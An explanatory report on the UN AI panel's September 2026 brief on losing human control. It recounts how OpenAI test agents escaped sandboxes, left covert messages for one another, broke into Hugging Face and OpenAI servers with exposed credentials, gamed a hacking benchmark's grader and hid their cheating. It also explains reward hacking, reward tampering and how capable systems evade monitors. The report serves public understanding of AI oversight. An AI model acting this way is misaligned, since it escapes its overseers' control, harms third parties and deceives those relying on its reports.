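# Government and expert reactions to the UN AI panel's September 2026 brief on losing human control

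## The UN panel, the OpenAI incident and the week in New York

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI is a group of 40 experts whom the United Nations General Assembly appointed to assess what science knows about artificial intelligence. On 21 September 2026 the panel published its first thematic brief, "AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control". The brief deals with an episode from May to July 2026 in which AI agents being tested at OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, broke into systems at OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. No human directed the steps the agents took to break in. The brief came out as national leaders gathered in New York for the General Assembly's annual session, two days before the UN Security Council met to discuss the dangers of the most advanced AI.

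*UN panel calls for stronger safeguards as AI agents advance* (UN News, published in Global Issues, 2026) describes an AI agent as software that carries out tasks by itself for a user, whereas a chatbot responds to questions or instructions. Frontier AI means the most capable models at a given time. Misalignment occurs when an AI system pursues goals that conflict with what its developers or users intend. The brief defines loss of control as the inability of humans to reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system.

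### The panel and its mandate

The panel originated in the Global Digital Compact, a statement of shared aims for digital technology that the UN General Assembly adopted in September 2024. The compact provided for two new AI institutions, a scientific panel and a regular meeting on governance, and left the details to later negotiation. The General Assembly set out those details in *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), usually cited as resolution 79/325, which it adopted without a vote on 26 August 2025.

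The resolution gives the panel 40 members, who serve three-year terms. The UN Secretary-General recommends candidates after an open call, and the General Assembly appoints the members. No more than two members may share a nationality or an affiliation, none may be a UN employee, and candidates must disclose conflicts of interest. Members serve "in their personal capacity", not as representatives of their governments or institutions. Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel* described the panel as the first global scientific body assigned to assess AI's impact. The members first met in person in Madrid in April 2026, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI.

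One co-chair must come from a developed country and the other from a developing one. The first two are Yoshua Bengio of Canada and Maria Ressa of the Philippines. Bengio, a computer scientist and pioneer of modern AI, has won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing. Ressa, a journalist, won the 2021 Nobel Peace Prize, as Rudaw noted. A secretariat under Amandeep Gill, the UN's envoy for digital technologies, handles logistics and provides other support at the panel's request. It does not direct the scientific work, and the UN neither reviews nor approves the findings, according to the press release for the brief, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026). The panel's warnings are therefore those of its 40 individual members, though newspapers often attribute them to "the UN".

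The resolution limits what those individuals may say as a panel. It calls for one annual summary report that is "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", with thematic briefs whenever the panel thinks them necessary. This means the panel may report evidence on questions that governments have to decide, but may not tell them what to decide. For example, it may report that no known method reliably keeps an AI agent within its instructions, but not that states should license such agents, ban them or sign a treaty about them. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* (2026) describes the mandate as "strictly scientific" and non-political, and says it includes recording where scientists disagree.

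In practice, a finding can read as a recommendation. Few readers will take a finding that safeguards are falling behind as neutral on whether somebody should improve them. The September brief makes no recommendations, but UN News headlined its story on the brief as a call for stronger safeguards.

The resolution also limits the panel to the non-military domain, so it can write about an AI agent that breaks into a company's servers but not about weapons or military uses of AI.

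### The Global Dialogue

The panel's findings are meant to inform the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which the resolution also created. Governments, companies, researchers and civil society groups take part in this yearly meeting, which lasts up to two days and alternates between Geneva and New York. The programme includes a high-level segment for governments, thematic discussions and a presentation of the panel's annual report. Besides safety, the topics listed in the resolution include human rights, open-source software, the compatibility of different countries' rules, and help for poorer countries that lack computing power and skills.

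The resolution does not give the Dialogue power to adopt binding rules. Each meeting ends with a summary by its two co-chairs. The co-chairs of the second meeting are also supposed to consult governments to find "common understandings" on priorities for international AI governance, as material for a review of the Global Digital Compact in the Assembly session that begins in September 2027. At that review, the Assembly may also decide whether the panel and the Dialogue continue, and on what terms.

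The September brief came out between the first Dialogue, held in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, and the next, due in New York in May 2027. The resolution provides for the annual report to be presented at the Dialogue and for the co-chairs to update the General Assembly up to twice a year, but it does not set any occasion on which governments must consider a thematic brief.

### The July report

The panel's first publication, the *Preliminary Report* of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, appeared on 1 July 2026, in time for Geneva. It covers seven domains, including the state of the science, the economy, security, human rights and child safety, and warns chiefly that present safeguards cannot keep up with AI systems' growing capabilities. It also describes a dilemma for policymakers, who need scientific evidence to govern AI well but may find it too late to act once the evidence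 is clear. Le Poidevin, reporting for Reuters, highlighted the estimate that the complexity of the tasks AI can handle doubles every four to seven months, which would soon bring work that takes people days or weeks within reach. The report finds it unclear whether productivity gains will lead to broader growth and how AI will affect jobs. It states that there are no scientific guarantees that AI agents will not violate instructions, and that evidence of cases where they do is accumulating. The evidence that Rudaw cited came from controlled laboratory settings, where AI systems had overridden their own safety instructions to avoid being shut down. Ressa went further than the report, saying in Global Issues' *‘The science is here’* (2026) that the risks to societies, security and the human species were already "too high".

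When the panel presented these findings, a case was already under way outside a laboratory. OpenAI's agents had been leaving one another unauthorised messages for seven weeks.

### The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident

AI companies train and test their models in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers that limit what a model's actions can affect. In May and June 2026, OpenAI was training several research models that it did not intend to release. Many of the sandboxes had no internet access and no channel for agents to communicate, but the agents found ways around both restrictions. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company's account of 26 August, dates the first unauthorized message to 12 May, when an agent left a note asking others for a missing file. Over the following weeks, the notes grew into an improvised message board where agents shared discoveries across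 training runs that OpenAI meant to keep separate.

In late May, one team at OpenAI observed an agent using the message board and some instances of forbidden internet access. But the leaders who later had to respond did not know about the board or understand its significance. On 4 July, the agents' activity caused an outage in an internal service. The company opened a security incident on 5 July, the day before the Global Dialogue began in Geneva, and the repairs happened to wipe the message board. Testing then resumed, and by 8 July the agents had built another one.

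The test behind the break-in was ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking ability. In each task, an agent must exploit a flaw in a piece of software and retrieve a hidden answer, called a flag. OpenAI ran it with weaker safeguards than its public products have, to measure the most the models could do. Some of the tasks may have no known solution. OpenAI's models had never produced a correct answer to 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the incident came from those 198. Agents looked for the answers elsewhere and inferred that Hugging Face might host them.

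Between 10 and 12 July the agents used Hugging Face user credentials they had found exposed on the internet to get inside the company's systems. They ran code on dozens of servers, gained administrator-level access in several clusters of machines, and collected credentials for databases, code repositories and cloud services. From 13 to 19 July they turned back to OpenAI's own network and gained full administrator access to a research cluster. Mainly responsible was an internal research model that OpenAI describes as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, then one of its most capable models. GPT-5.6 Sol agents played a smaller part. Fortune's *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (2026) quoted Hugging Face's count of "tens of thousands of automated actions" against its systems.

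This effort gained the agents nothing. Most of them already had the correct flag through an easier form of cheating, and OpenAI's version of the grader did not check how they had found it. But some had read the public documentation for ExploitGym, which describes a grader that does check whether an agent found the flag by the intended route, so they kept attacking Hugging Face for days in search of a proper solution.

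OpenAI published parts of the agents' written reasoning, including passages in which agents recognised the problem. One agent described the attack on Hugging Face as "arguably unauthorized" and then went back to looking for a solution. *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, the brief by the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, adds in its summary that agents cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it.

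OpenAI's description of the motive changed somewhat as it learned more. On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) wrote that the models had been "hyperfocused" on solving the test and had gone to extreme lengths for a narrow goal. The August account describes agents that stopped working on their own tasks and began to gather access and credentials for the group, which some of them called a "swarm". They divided up the work and passed goals to one another, but also got in each other's way.

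The known damage was small given how deep the access was. The agents obtained a limited amount of private data from Hugging Face, and copied some private evaluation data hosted there into a publicly visible dataset. OpenAI reported no effect on its customers' data or its products. It found that agents had also used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on four other services during the incident, and a few more accounts in other evaluations, but as of 28 July it had identified nothing else on the scale of the Hugging Face intrusion. Most of these assurances come from OpenAI, which had an interest in giving them. It brought in outside advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, to check its understanding of what the models had done. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, investigated the models' behaviour separately and published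 their own report on 26 August. The panel drew on disclosures by OpenAI and Hugging Face, METR's investigation and wider research.

Hugging Face detected the intrusion, stopped it on its own systems and made it public on 16 July, before OpenAI had noticed its own part in it. An alert on 19 July led OpenAI to the agents' activity. The company connected the activity to Hugging Face on 20 July and disclosed its involvement on 21 July. *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reports that OpenAI's staff were unaware of the hack for "several days". By OpenAI's own timeline, about nine days passed between the first execution of code on Hugging Face's servers and the discovery of who was responsible. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" for itself and for the world.

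### The week of 21 September

World leaders travel to New York each September for the high-level week of the UN General Assembly. Its main event is the general debate, a series of national speeches on whatever each government thinks important. The leaders also hold several other meetings around it.

The panel released the brief on Monday 21 September as an "advance unedited version", which it expects to update, and offered members for interviews during the week. The general debate opened the next day. AI came up in 128 of its 194 statements, according to *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), an analysis by New York University's Center on International Cooperation. Four years earlier, only five delegations had raised the subject.

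These numbers measure how much governments were talking about AI, but not how many had read the brief or cared about it. Days before the session opened, Secretary-General António Guterres had named runaway AI as one of three existential threats, and the summer's news had given speakers plenty of other reasons to mention the subject. A head of government who warned about AI that week may have been responding to the panel, to OpenAI's disclosures, or to worries at home about jobs. Only a statement that names the panel or its brief is clearly a reaction to it.

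On Wednesday 23 September the Security Council held its own meeting, titled "Artificial Intelligence and International Security". The Council has 15 members, five of them permanent with a veto, and its presidency rotates monthly. France, which held the presidency in September, convened the meeting as a ministerial briefing, in which invited speakers address the Council before its members respond. The French foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, chaired it. France argued that AI is a matter of international security because it makes knowledge with both peaceful and harmful uses easier to obtain, in cyber operations, biology and chemistry.

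Four people briefed the members, according to 尚 and 谭's (2026) report for the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对*: Bengio, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of the rival AI company Anthropic, and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face. Two of the four ran the companies involved in the summer's break-in. The Brussels Times' *AI executives to address UN Security Council on Wednesday* (2026) reported that Bengio was scheduled to speak first and Altman second, with Amodei and Delangue joining remotely.

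The briefers agreed that fast-moving AI brings risks and regulatory problems. Reuters' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026) reported warnings that systems could soon improve themselves and escape human control. Altman told the Council that companies should not build systems without strong evidence that they can align, monitor and secure them, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). Amodei named misuse (for instance, to make biological weapons) and loss of control as the two main dangers.

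Bengio asked for a common definition of AI incidents, a shared system for reporting them, and international agreements to promote AI that is safe by design. The panel is not allowed to make policy proposals like these. Bengio could make them as an individual, but an audience that knew him as the panel's co-chair could easily attribute them to the panel. Representatives of the United States, China, Britain and Russia were among the other speakers at the meeting. The same day, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had accessed a government database of health statistics.

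The Council first met on AI in July 2023, under Britain's presidency and with the British foreign secretary in the chair, according to ThePrint's *UN Security Council holds first meeting to address risks of artificial intelligence*. The United States led another meeting in 2024, and Envoy's *Security Council Confronts AI* counts South Korea's debate of September 2025 as the third formal one. Bengio was also listed as a briefer for that debate, but Security Council Report's *High-Level Open Debate on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a broad agenda covering the implications of AI for peace and security in general. The Center on International Cooperation calls the 2026 meeting the Council's first to focus specifically on safety risks from increasingly capable AI systems, including the possible loss of human control.

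France had decided on the meeting before the panel released its brief. Journal du Net's *Le Conseil de sécurité de l'ONU devrait se réunir la semaine prochaine* (2026) reported the plan on 15 September, six days before the release, and Altman's participation was also public before the brief came out.

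## What the September brief found and whether it called for action

In July, people stopped the AI agents that had broken into Hugging Face, but the panel's main finding is that this gives no assurance about more capable agents. To reach this conclusion, the panel describes the conditions in which people might lose control of an AI system, explains how training can give a system goals that nobody intended, and considers whether current safeguards would hold against a system able to understand them.

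### Three conditions

Researchers have long warned that loss of control could follow from a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allows it, Bengio said in the press release for the brief, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026). He added that the three had now come together "in a real system, not a laboratory".

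All three conditions are clear in OpenAI's account of the summer. The agents pursued flags by routes that the company had forbidden. They had the skill to turn exposed credentials into administrator-level access, and the leaky sandboxes and weakened safeguards around them allowed them to do so. If any one of the three conditions had been missing, the break-in would probably have failed. An agent with the same goal but poor hacking skills would not have got into Hugging Face's servers, and a well-sealed sandbox would have contained a skilled one.

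Developers can therefore intervene in three places, but the conditions affect one another. A sandbox that holds a weak agent may not hold a strong one, so the environment becomes more permissive as capability grows, even if nobody changes it. Bengio made a similar argument at a meeting AI Safety Connect organised at UN headquarters during the General Assembly session. According to a Manila Times report, *Experts warn about AI safety at UN forum* (2026), he called cybersecurity and human monitoring necessary but said they could not be the only safeguards. A system might get around them through people, for instance by persuading someone to do what it could not do itself. If he is right, a lasting remedy must address the misaligned goal.

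The panel uses "goal", "seek", "cheat" and "try" as "shorthand for observable, goal-directed behavior", according to a note quoted in a critical article, *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior* (Tucker, Dignum and Ericson, 2026). The words do not imply a humanlike mind or subjective experience. In the note, the panel also attributes the behaviour to companies' deliberate choices about training, testing and deployment, including how much access they give a system. So when the panel says an agent had a misaligned goal, it is describing what the agent did and what it would probably do again in similar circumstances.

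### How training can produce unintended goals

Ten days before the panel released the brief, its co-chair, Bengio, published a longer explanation of the mechanism under his own name. *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* describes two stages of training. In the first, pretraining, a model learns to imitate an enormous body of human writing. People wrote that text while pursuing their own aims, and Bengio argues that when a model reproduces patterns in the text, it also reproduces some of those aims.

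The second stage is reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task, a person or program scores the attempt, and the training process adjusts the network to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Developers use this to teach models to reason through problems with checkable answers, to act in the world with software tools, and to behave in ways that human raters approve of. The model keeps behaving in the ways that scored well after training ends and the scoring stops.

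Training pushes up a score that is only a stand-in for what the developers want. This does no harm while the score and their real aim rise together, but a model that tries many strategies may come across one that raises the score while progress towards that aim stalls or reverses. This is called reward hacking, which *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* (Biddulph and Carroll, 2026) describes as exploiting unintended loopholes in a reward function, the rule that turns behaviour into a score.

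*Alignment Forecasting* (2026), a paper on predicting misalignment from training data, gives an example in one of its test questions. A student wants help with a paper on climate change and says they will judge the advice by the number of relevant references. Three of the four possible answers offer sensible advice, such as choosing sources that directly support each claim. The fourth tells the student to add many references whether or not they are relevant, which raises the count but makes the paper worse.

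Reward tampering means interfering with the scoring itself. In the student's case, the system would alter the tally instead of padding the bibliography. The two problems need different remedies. A student who notices the padding can switch to a better measure, such as whether each reference supports the sentence it follows, but no measure helps much if the system can change the result afterwards.

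Most of the agents got their flags through a shortcut that was a plain case of reward hacking. It is harder to explain why agents also gathered passwords and access they had not been asked to get. One explanation, given in Bengio's post, is that staying in operation, learning about the world and gaining control over it help with almost any goal, so a system may pursue them without being trained to. Researchers call these instrumental goals.

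Even more strangely, some agents "willingly took the risk of getting no reward at all" for the benefit of the group, according to the panel. Bengio expects agents with overlapping goals to communicate and cooperate, but that explains sharing hints better than it explains giving up a score. He presents his explanations as hypotheses, and the sacrifices are a good reason to keep treating them that way.

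The panel draws two lessons in the press release. The immediate one is that people overlooked basic cybersecurity practices and that safeguards are not keeping pace with capabilities. The "more insidious and grave concern" is that present training methods can give agents aims nobody assigned them, and the agents may then knowingly break safety rules and hide what they did. If only the first lesson holds, OpenAI can fix the problem with better sandboxes and faster alarms. If the second holds too, those repairs would not remove the cause, and training may give the next model the same tendencies and more skill.

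### Why greater capability can make detection harder

The panel finds that greater capability can help misaligned systems find loopholes and conceal their actions. In Bengio's description, a model trained on rewards searches for the actions most likely to achieve its goals, and a larger model that has trained for longer searches better. A strong model may therefore quickly find a flaw in its grader that a weak one might never discover. At first, the developers see only a rising score, which looks like progress.

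The same process can also produce concealment. When raters penalise the misbehaviour they notice, training discourages both misbehaving and getting caught. A model that cannot predict what raters will notice can avoid the penalty only by behaving well, but a more capable model can also avoid it by misbehaving where raters won't notice. Flattery is a mild version that most users have seen. Raters often prefer an answer that tells them what they want to hear over one that is true, so training on their approval produces some flattery along with the helpfulness.

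The UN's Scientific Advisory Board, which is separate from the panel, takes a similar view of the available tools in its brief on AI deception. According to the United Nations University's summary, the board judges that analysing a system's text, testing it from outside and inspecting its internal workings can all help, but none is sufficient alone. Developers can also change incentives or limit a system's access, though the system may adapt in response.

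More capable systems are not necessarily harder to read. Reinforcement learning raises a model's scores by adjusting its internal weights, but Biddulph and Carroll raised them by rewriting the model's instructions. In environments with exploitable scoring, the rewritten instructions described the cheating strategies in plain language. Deleting those passages improved the model's behaviour and kept the legitimate gains. Their paper, published in November, after the brief, suggests that the training method affects how visible cheating is, although they already knew the environments they used were exploitable.

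Being able to evade oversight is also different from tending to do so. The House of Lords Library cites a December 2025 report in which Britain's AI Security Institute found that models had improved in some of the capabilities they would need to evade human control. The library adds that nobody knows whether AI systems would use them. The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident is evidence on that question, because agents in at least one setting did get around restrictions and hide what they had done.

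### What stopping the agents does and does not show

The panel does not find the incident's outcome reassuring, although the agents lost their access and the known damage was small. The agents left a written trail on their message board, and OpenAI still took weeks to understand what was going on. Safeguards this slow may not work against agents that leave no trail.

The sample is also biased, because investigators can study only the incidents that somebody detected. A list of known incidents will therefore make monitoring look better than it is, and nobody can tell from the list by how much.

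The panel adds in the press release that this is "not only a question of speed". Companies could close the gap with more money and staff if safeguards merely lagged behind capabilities, but the panel leaves open whether today's safeguards would still work against agents that can figure out how the safeguards operate and get around them. For example, a monitor that looks for a known kind of network traffic may catch every agent until it encounters one that knows about the monitor.

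The panel gives neither a probability nor a date for severe loss of control. In passages that Tucker and colleagues quote, it says that some experts consider human marginalisation or extinction plausible while others dismiss both as highly unlikely, and it concludes that "no reliable estimate of these outcomes' likelihood is available". The House of Lords Library also reports that experts disagree about when, if ever, active loss of control will become a significant risk. The panel separates what the incident shows from what might happen later, and it does not treat the uncertainty as evidence that AI systems will stay controllable.

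"No assurance" describes only the state of the evidence, and it would be just as true if the chance of disaster were one in three or one in a million. The finding means that "we stopped this one" does not establish "we can stop the next". The brief does not estimate how likely a disaster is, so a finance minister could not work out from it how much to spend on the problem.

The definition of loss of control also covers more than catastrophe. It applies when people cannot *reliably* direct, constrain or stop a system, so a system that they can usually but not always stop would meet it. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI does not say that humans lost control in July. On its web page, it calls the incident one of the clearest real-world warnings yet of "one possible route" to that outcome.

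### Options from other industries

The panel reviews how aviation, nuclear power, cybersecurity and medicine manage danger, and presents their methods as options for decision-makers. Of these, incident reporting follows most directly from its findings. Airlines share reports of accidents and near misses so that others can correct a fault before it kills someone. The panel points out that a failure at one company can affect others, including abroad, and that no company or government sees enough incidents on its own to spot every new pattern. In the summer's events, for example, OpenAI had the agents and their message board, Hugging Face had the signs of an intrusion, and for days neither company knew that the two were connected.

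Independent scrutiny means that outsiders examine a system or its records, so the public does not have to rely on the developer's word. METR and Redwood Research did this after the break-in. Nuclear regulators do it both before and after a plant starts up. Requiring review beforehand would demand much more of a company that trains several experimental models at once.

The panel argues for layered safeguards, known as defence in depth, because "neither alignment or technical controls are known to work perfectly". If three safeguards each failed one time in ten, and their failures were unrelated, all three would fail together only once in a thousand times (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001). But the failures would be related if an agent with administrator access switched off all three at once, and the combined failure rate could then rise as high as one in ten.

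In the press release, Qinghua Lu, a panel member who works on AI engineering and safety, said existing practices give AI developers a start but may not be enough as agents become more capable, autonomous and difficult to monitor. Lu wants assurance to cover both the AI and the system around it. Aircraft and reactors fail in complicated ways, but they do not work out how their safety systems operate and plan around them, as an AI agent might.

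The last two options are financial. The panel describes civil liability as an established way to make those responsible for unsafe activity bear some of its costs, but lists three difficulties in applying it to advanced AI. The first is establishing causation. In the Hugging Face case, a court might have to divide responsibility between the company that trained the agents and whoever left credentials exposed on the internet. The second is deciding what counts as reasonable care when the technology is changing this fast. The third is that some losses may be too large for a single firm to cover.

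Insurance could spread large losses, and insurers could charge less to companies that take better precautions. Tucker and colleagues report that the panel raises this role for insurers too. But insurers usually set prices from past claims, and break-ins by AI agents have produced few.

All of these options would add protection or a consequence for carelessness, so the list leans towards doing more. The panel leaves the choice to governments and companies, but suggests that they may need to shift their attention because the governance challenge is moving from AI models to AI agents. A rule that applies when a company releases a model would not have covered the main agents in the incident, since OpenAI never meant to release the research models behind them.

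### Did the panel call for action?

The panel states on its web page that the brief reviews options "rather than issuing recommendations". This matches the panel's mandate and the form of the options. By contrast, the Scientific Advisory Board, in its brief on deception, "calls for" stronger international cooperation, shared evaluation standards and earlier action.

The press release is more forceful. Most newspapers picked up its line that "in simple terms, the traditional model of safeguarding is unravelling." This is a judgement about the state of the world, not a call for action, so it stays within the mandate. But it is stronger than the reasoning just before it, where the panel leaves open whether today's safeguards will work against agents that understand them.

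The panel also suggests in the release that AI safety "may be becoming a matter of collective security". In UN usage, collective security means that states treat a threat to one as the concern of all. The wording is tentative, but diplomats preparing for that week's Security Council meeting almost certainly noticed it.

The plainest demand in the press release comes from Lu, who said, "We need to adapt existing safeguards and develop new ones." The release presents this as one member's view and does not specify who "we" are.

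Bengio went much further outside the panel's publications. In his post of 11 September, he wrote that AI misbehaviour could grow more severe unless developers revisit the principles they use to train the most advanced models. RTL Today's *'We're losing control,' AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio tells AFP* (2026) reported on 16 September that he wanted guardrails similar to nuclear arms controls. A week later, he told the UN Security Council that it faced "an unprecedented threat" (*Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council*). The introduction to the speech on his website ends, "We must act now."

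His estimate of the danger also differs from the panel's. At the AI Safety Connect meeting, he called it "almost certain" that some AIs will be smart enough to get through our defences if capabilities keep growing and nobody solves alignment. This claim is conditional and doesn't predict extinction, but it is far more definite than anything the panel has said about likelihood. Readers who heard him present both his own view and the panel's within a few days had little reason to distinguish them.

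Some headlines then broadened the claim about what was unravelling. The press release had applied the word to a traditional model of safeguarding, meaning a general approach. Xinhua's *Traditional safeguards for AI agents are unraveling* (2026) stayed close to this and quoted the release at length. Common Dreams' *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'* (2026) applied it to the guardrails now in use. The News International's *UN experts say AI safety is ‘unravelling’* (2026) applied it to AI safety as a whole, and credited the judgement to "a new United Nations report", although the findings are the panel's own.

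These three headlines report a warning, but the UN's own news service presented it as a request. Its story, which Global Issues republished, opens by saying that the panel "called on Monday" for AI safeguards to be adapted because "current firewalls" are unravelling. The press release does not mention firewalls, which filter network traffic. The call closely resembles Lu's sentence but is attributed to the panel, and the headline goes further by replacing "adapt" with "stronger".

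In July, UN communications staff had also blurred the distinction between findings and calls for action. UNRIC's *AI explained*, an explainer on the panel's first report from the UN's regional information centre for Western Europe, is subtitled "Why the world needs to act now", but its text describes the panel's role as "scientific rather than regulatory". UN News (2026) listed the report's findings, then described the governance, investment and policies that safe use of AI "requires".

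On 14 September, a week before the brief, the UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, wrote a letter asking states and companies to act urgently on AI. He wrote as head of an office whose work includes pressing governments to change what they do. The panel had no part in the letter, and its mandate would not allow it to send one.

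## The United States: no international control of AI

The brief makes no recommendations, so a government can accept all its findings and still oppose international rules on AI. The United States had opposed such rules since at least September 2025, and in February 2026 it and Paraguay were the only countries to vote against appointing the panel's members. President Donald Trump and his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, both restated this position the week the brief came out. Trump made light of the danger, while Kratsios argued that worries about control do not justify a pause or new international structures.

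### From consensus to a vote against

The United States was more open to a UN role in AI under President Joe Biden, when it introduced the General Assembly's first resolution on the subject, which called for safe, secure and trustworthy systems. Sierra Leone's foreign minister later said in a Security Council debate, according to the UN transcript, that 120 countries co-sponsored the resolution and all 193 members joined the consensus.

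Trump's second administration did not block the panel at first. The United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*, an account of the August 2025 meeting that created the panel and the Global Dialogue, reports no American statement on that resolution. Denmark's delegate, speaking for the European Union, welcomed the consensus. At the same meeting, the United States demanded a vote on a routine text about UN cooperation with the Commonwealth of Independent States, a group of former Soviet republics, and cast the only vote against it. Its delegate called the text duplicative and a distraction from keeping the peace. The United States was willing to oppose that text alone, so it could have opposed the AI resolution too.

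In a speech of less than five minutes on 24 September 2025, Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, told the Security Council that the United States "totally" rejected all efforts by international organisations to "assert centralized control and global governance of AI" (Briefly, *U.S. breaks with UN on global AI oversight*). According to Digital Watch's *UNGA 80, US rejects a centralised AI rulebook*, the United States argued that the UN is the wrong venue and that countries should keep control of their own AI policies. The National Interest's *Kratsios On AI*, a sympathetic American commentary, interpreted the speech to mean that the UN would not dictate American policy and that the United States intended to lead the world in AI "in perpetuity".

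Some of the confusion in this dispute comes from the phrase "global governance". The Assembly had just created the Global Dialogue in the name of global governance, but the Dialogue cannot bind anyone. Kratsios put the phrase beside "centralized control", which suggests an international body with authority over AI. No such body existed, but several speakers at the same Council debate wanted steps toward one. Panama's representative asked the Council to promote international standards and independent audits of AI systems. Sierra Leone's minister called for a global governance framework to keep a few countries and companies from holding so much power over everyone else.

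The United States openly broke with the panel on 12 February 2026, when the General Assembly met to appoint the panel's 40 members. The United States asked for a recorded vote and lost it by 117 to 2, with Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. The Assembly's other 72 members did not vote. Newsday reported that American allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, as did Russia and China.

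Lauren Lovelace, a counsellor at the US Mission to the UN, objected to the panel "as currently constituted" and called it and the Global Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". Changing the panel's members could address the first objection but not the second, since new members would not give the UN any more competence. She urged the UN to keep to its core missions of peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid. She also said that the United States would not "cede authority over AI" to international organisations that authoritarian governments might influence, and complained that the UN had chosen the panel's members in a "non-transparent way".

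UN Secretary-General António Guterres said that the panel's 40 members came from more than 2,600 candidates, after an independent review by two UN agencies and the UN's technology office. This identifies the reviewers but not their reasons for preferring one candidate to another, so the complaint about transparency has some merit.

The worry about authoritarian influence is harder to assess. China and the United States each have two of the panel's 40 members, the most any country may have. Because the Assembly voted on the list as a whole, the United States voted against its own two nationals, the computer scientist Vipin Kumar and the linguist Martha Palmer. Members do not represent their governments, but Ukraine gave a reason to doubt that this rule prevents government influence. It supported the panel but abstained because of the Russian member, Andrei Neznamov, who it said had close links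 with Russian institutions and a role in managing a leading state-owned bank. Even a badly compromised panel would have no authority over AI. It could publish a misleading report, but governments and scientists could dispute it.

### Trump's speech to the General Assembly

Trump addressed the Assembly on 22 September, the day after the panel released the brief. AFP's *Trump renames artificial intelligence as 'super intelligence', rejects international regulation of AI* (2026) quoted him as saying the United States "totally rejects" any attempt to set up a "globalist scheme" for controlling AI. Kratsios had also used the word "totally" a year earlier. Xinhua's *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026) quoted Trump as saying, "We're going to encourage it, not rein it in."

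Most headlines were about Trump's announcement that American government documents would now call the technology "super intelligence", because, he said, "artificial" made it sound fake. He hoped the rest of the world would follow. Stan (2026) observed in *Trump renames AI 'super intelligence' at the UN* that the term comes from the AI companies and is not neutral. Researchers generally use "superintelligence" for a hypothetical system far better than people at nearly every intellectual task, and people who fear losing control of AI worry most about such systems. If federal documents use the same word for an ordinary chatbot, readers will find it harder to tell which kind of system a policy covers. Stan also cautioned that no official transcript was available that day and that published versions of the speech differ in places.

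Trump acknowledged that "every major new technology brings challenges, and super intelligence is no exception". He then compared people who warn about AI with people who, he said, had predicted that global warming would kill everyone within 12 years. AFP pointed out that scientists overwhelmingly agree that humans are causing climate change. The comparison also has little bearing on the brief, in which the panel predicts no catastrophe.

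Trump said the United States would respond to the challenges by watching AI closely through the Department of Justice, and would continue to lead the field safely and responsibly, according to Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026). The department prosecutes federal crimes and represents the government in court, so most of its work begins after something has gone wrong. The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident would be an awkward case for it because federal computer-crime law is mainly aimed at people who intentionally enter systems without permission, and no human directed the agents' break-in. Prosecutors could still investigate whether the company had broken other laws, and the prospect of an investigation might make developers more careful.

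Trump had claimed wider powers earlier in the month. On 12 September Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published an essay asking AI companies to slow down. Trump replied on Truth Social that the existential threat was a "hoax" and that the only safeguard AI needed was a "high IQ" president, according to *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme' as Amodei and Altman head* (Roytburg, 2026). In the same post he wrote that his administration had "CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" over AI companies, and he singled out Amodei by name.

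The administration had already used some of this power. Roytburg reports that the Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a rare step, and that the government had stalled the release of the company's Mythos model. Trump's objection is therefore to foreign control of AI companies, and he is willing to have his own government control them when he sees a reason to.

### Kratsios at the Security Council

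Kratsios spoke the next day at the Council's meeting on frontier AI. Britain's foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, had argued there that governments could not leave it to the companies to prevent disaster. Kratsios said that worries about the control of AI were "not a reason to pause its further development" or to constrain it with a new structure for global governance. Borenstein and Peltz (2026), in *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council that it could be*, also quoted him as telling "our allies and partners" that the United States wanted them to share in the technology's benefits. He was one of the few speakers to use Trump's new name for AI.

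Kratsios's argument is more careful than Trump's. Calling the danger a hoax means rejecting the panel's findings, or at least ignoring them. Kratsios's statement concerns only what governments should do, so he could accept all the panel's findings, including those on the break-in, its causes and the state of safeguards, and still hold that American authorities should deal with American companies.

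He also warned that international dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", according to the Center on International Cooperation. The word "drift" explains why the United States would object even though neither the panel nor the Global Dialogue can order anyone to do anything. If institutions gain authority gradually, a government that wants to prevent this has to object while they are still weak. Governments might first agree on what counts as an AI incident, then on a duty to report incidents, then on standards for preventing them, and finally on inspectors to check that the standards are met. Bengio, the panel's co-chair, had just asked the same meeting for something close to the first two steps.

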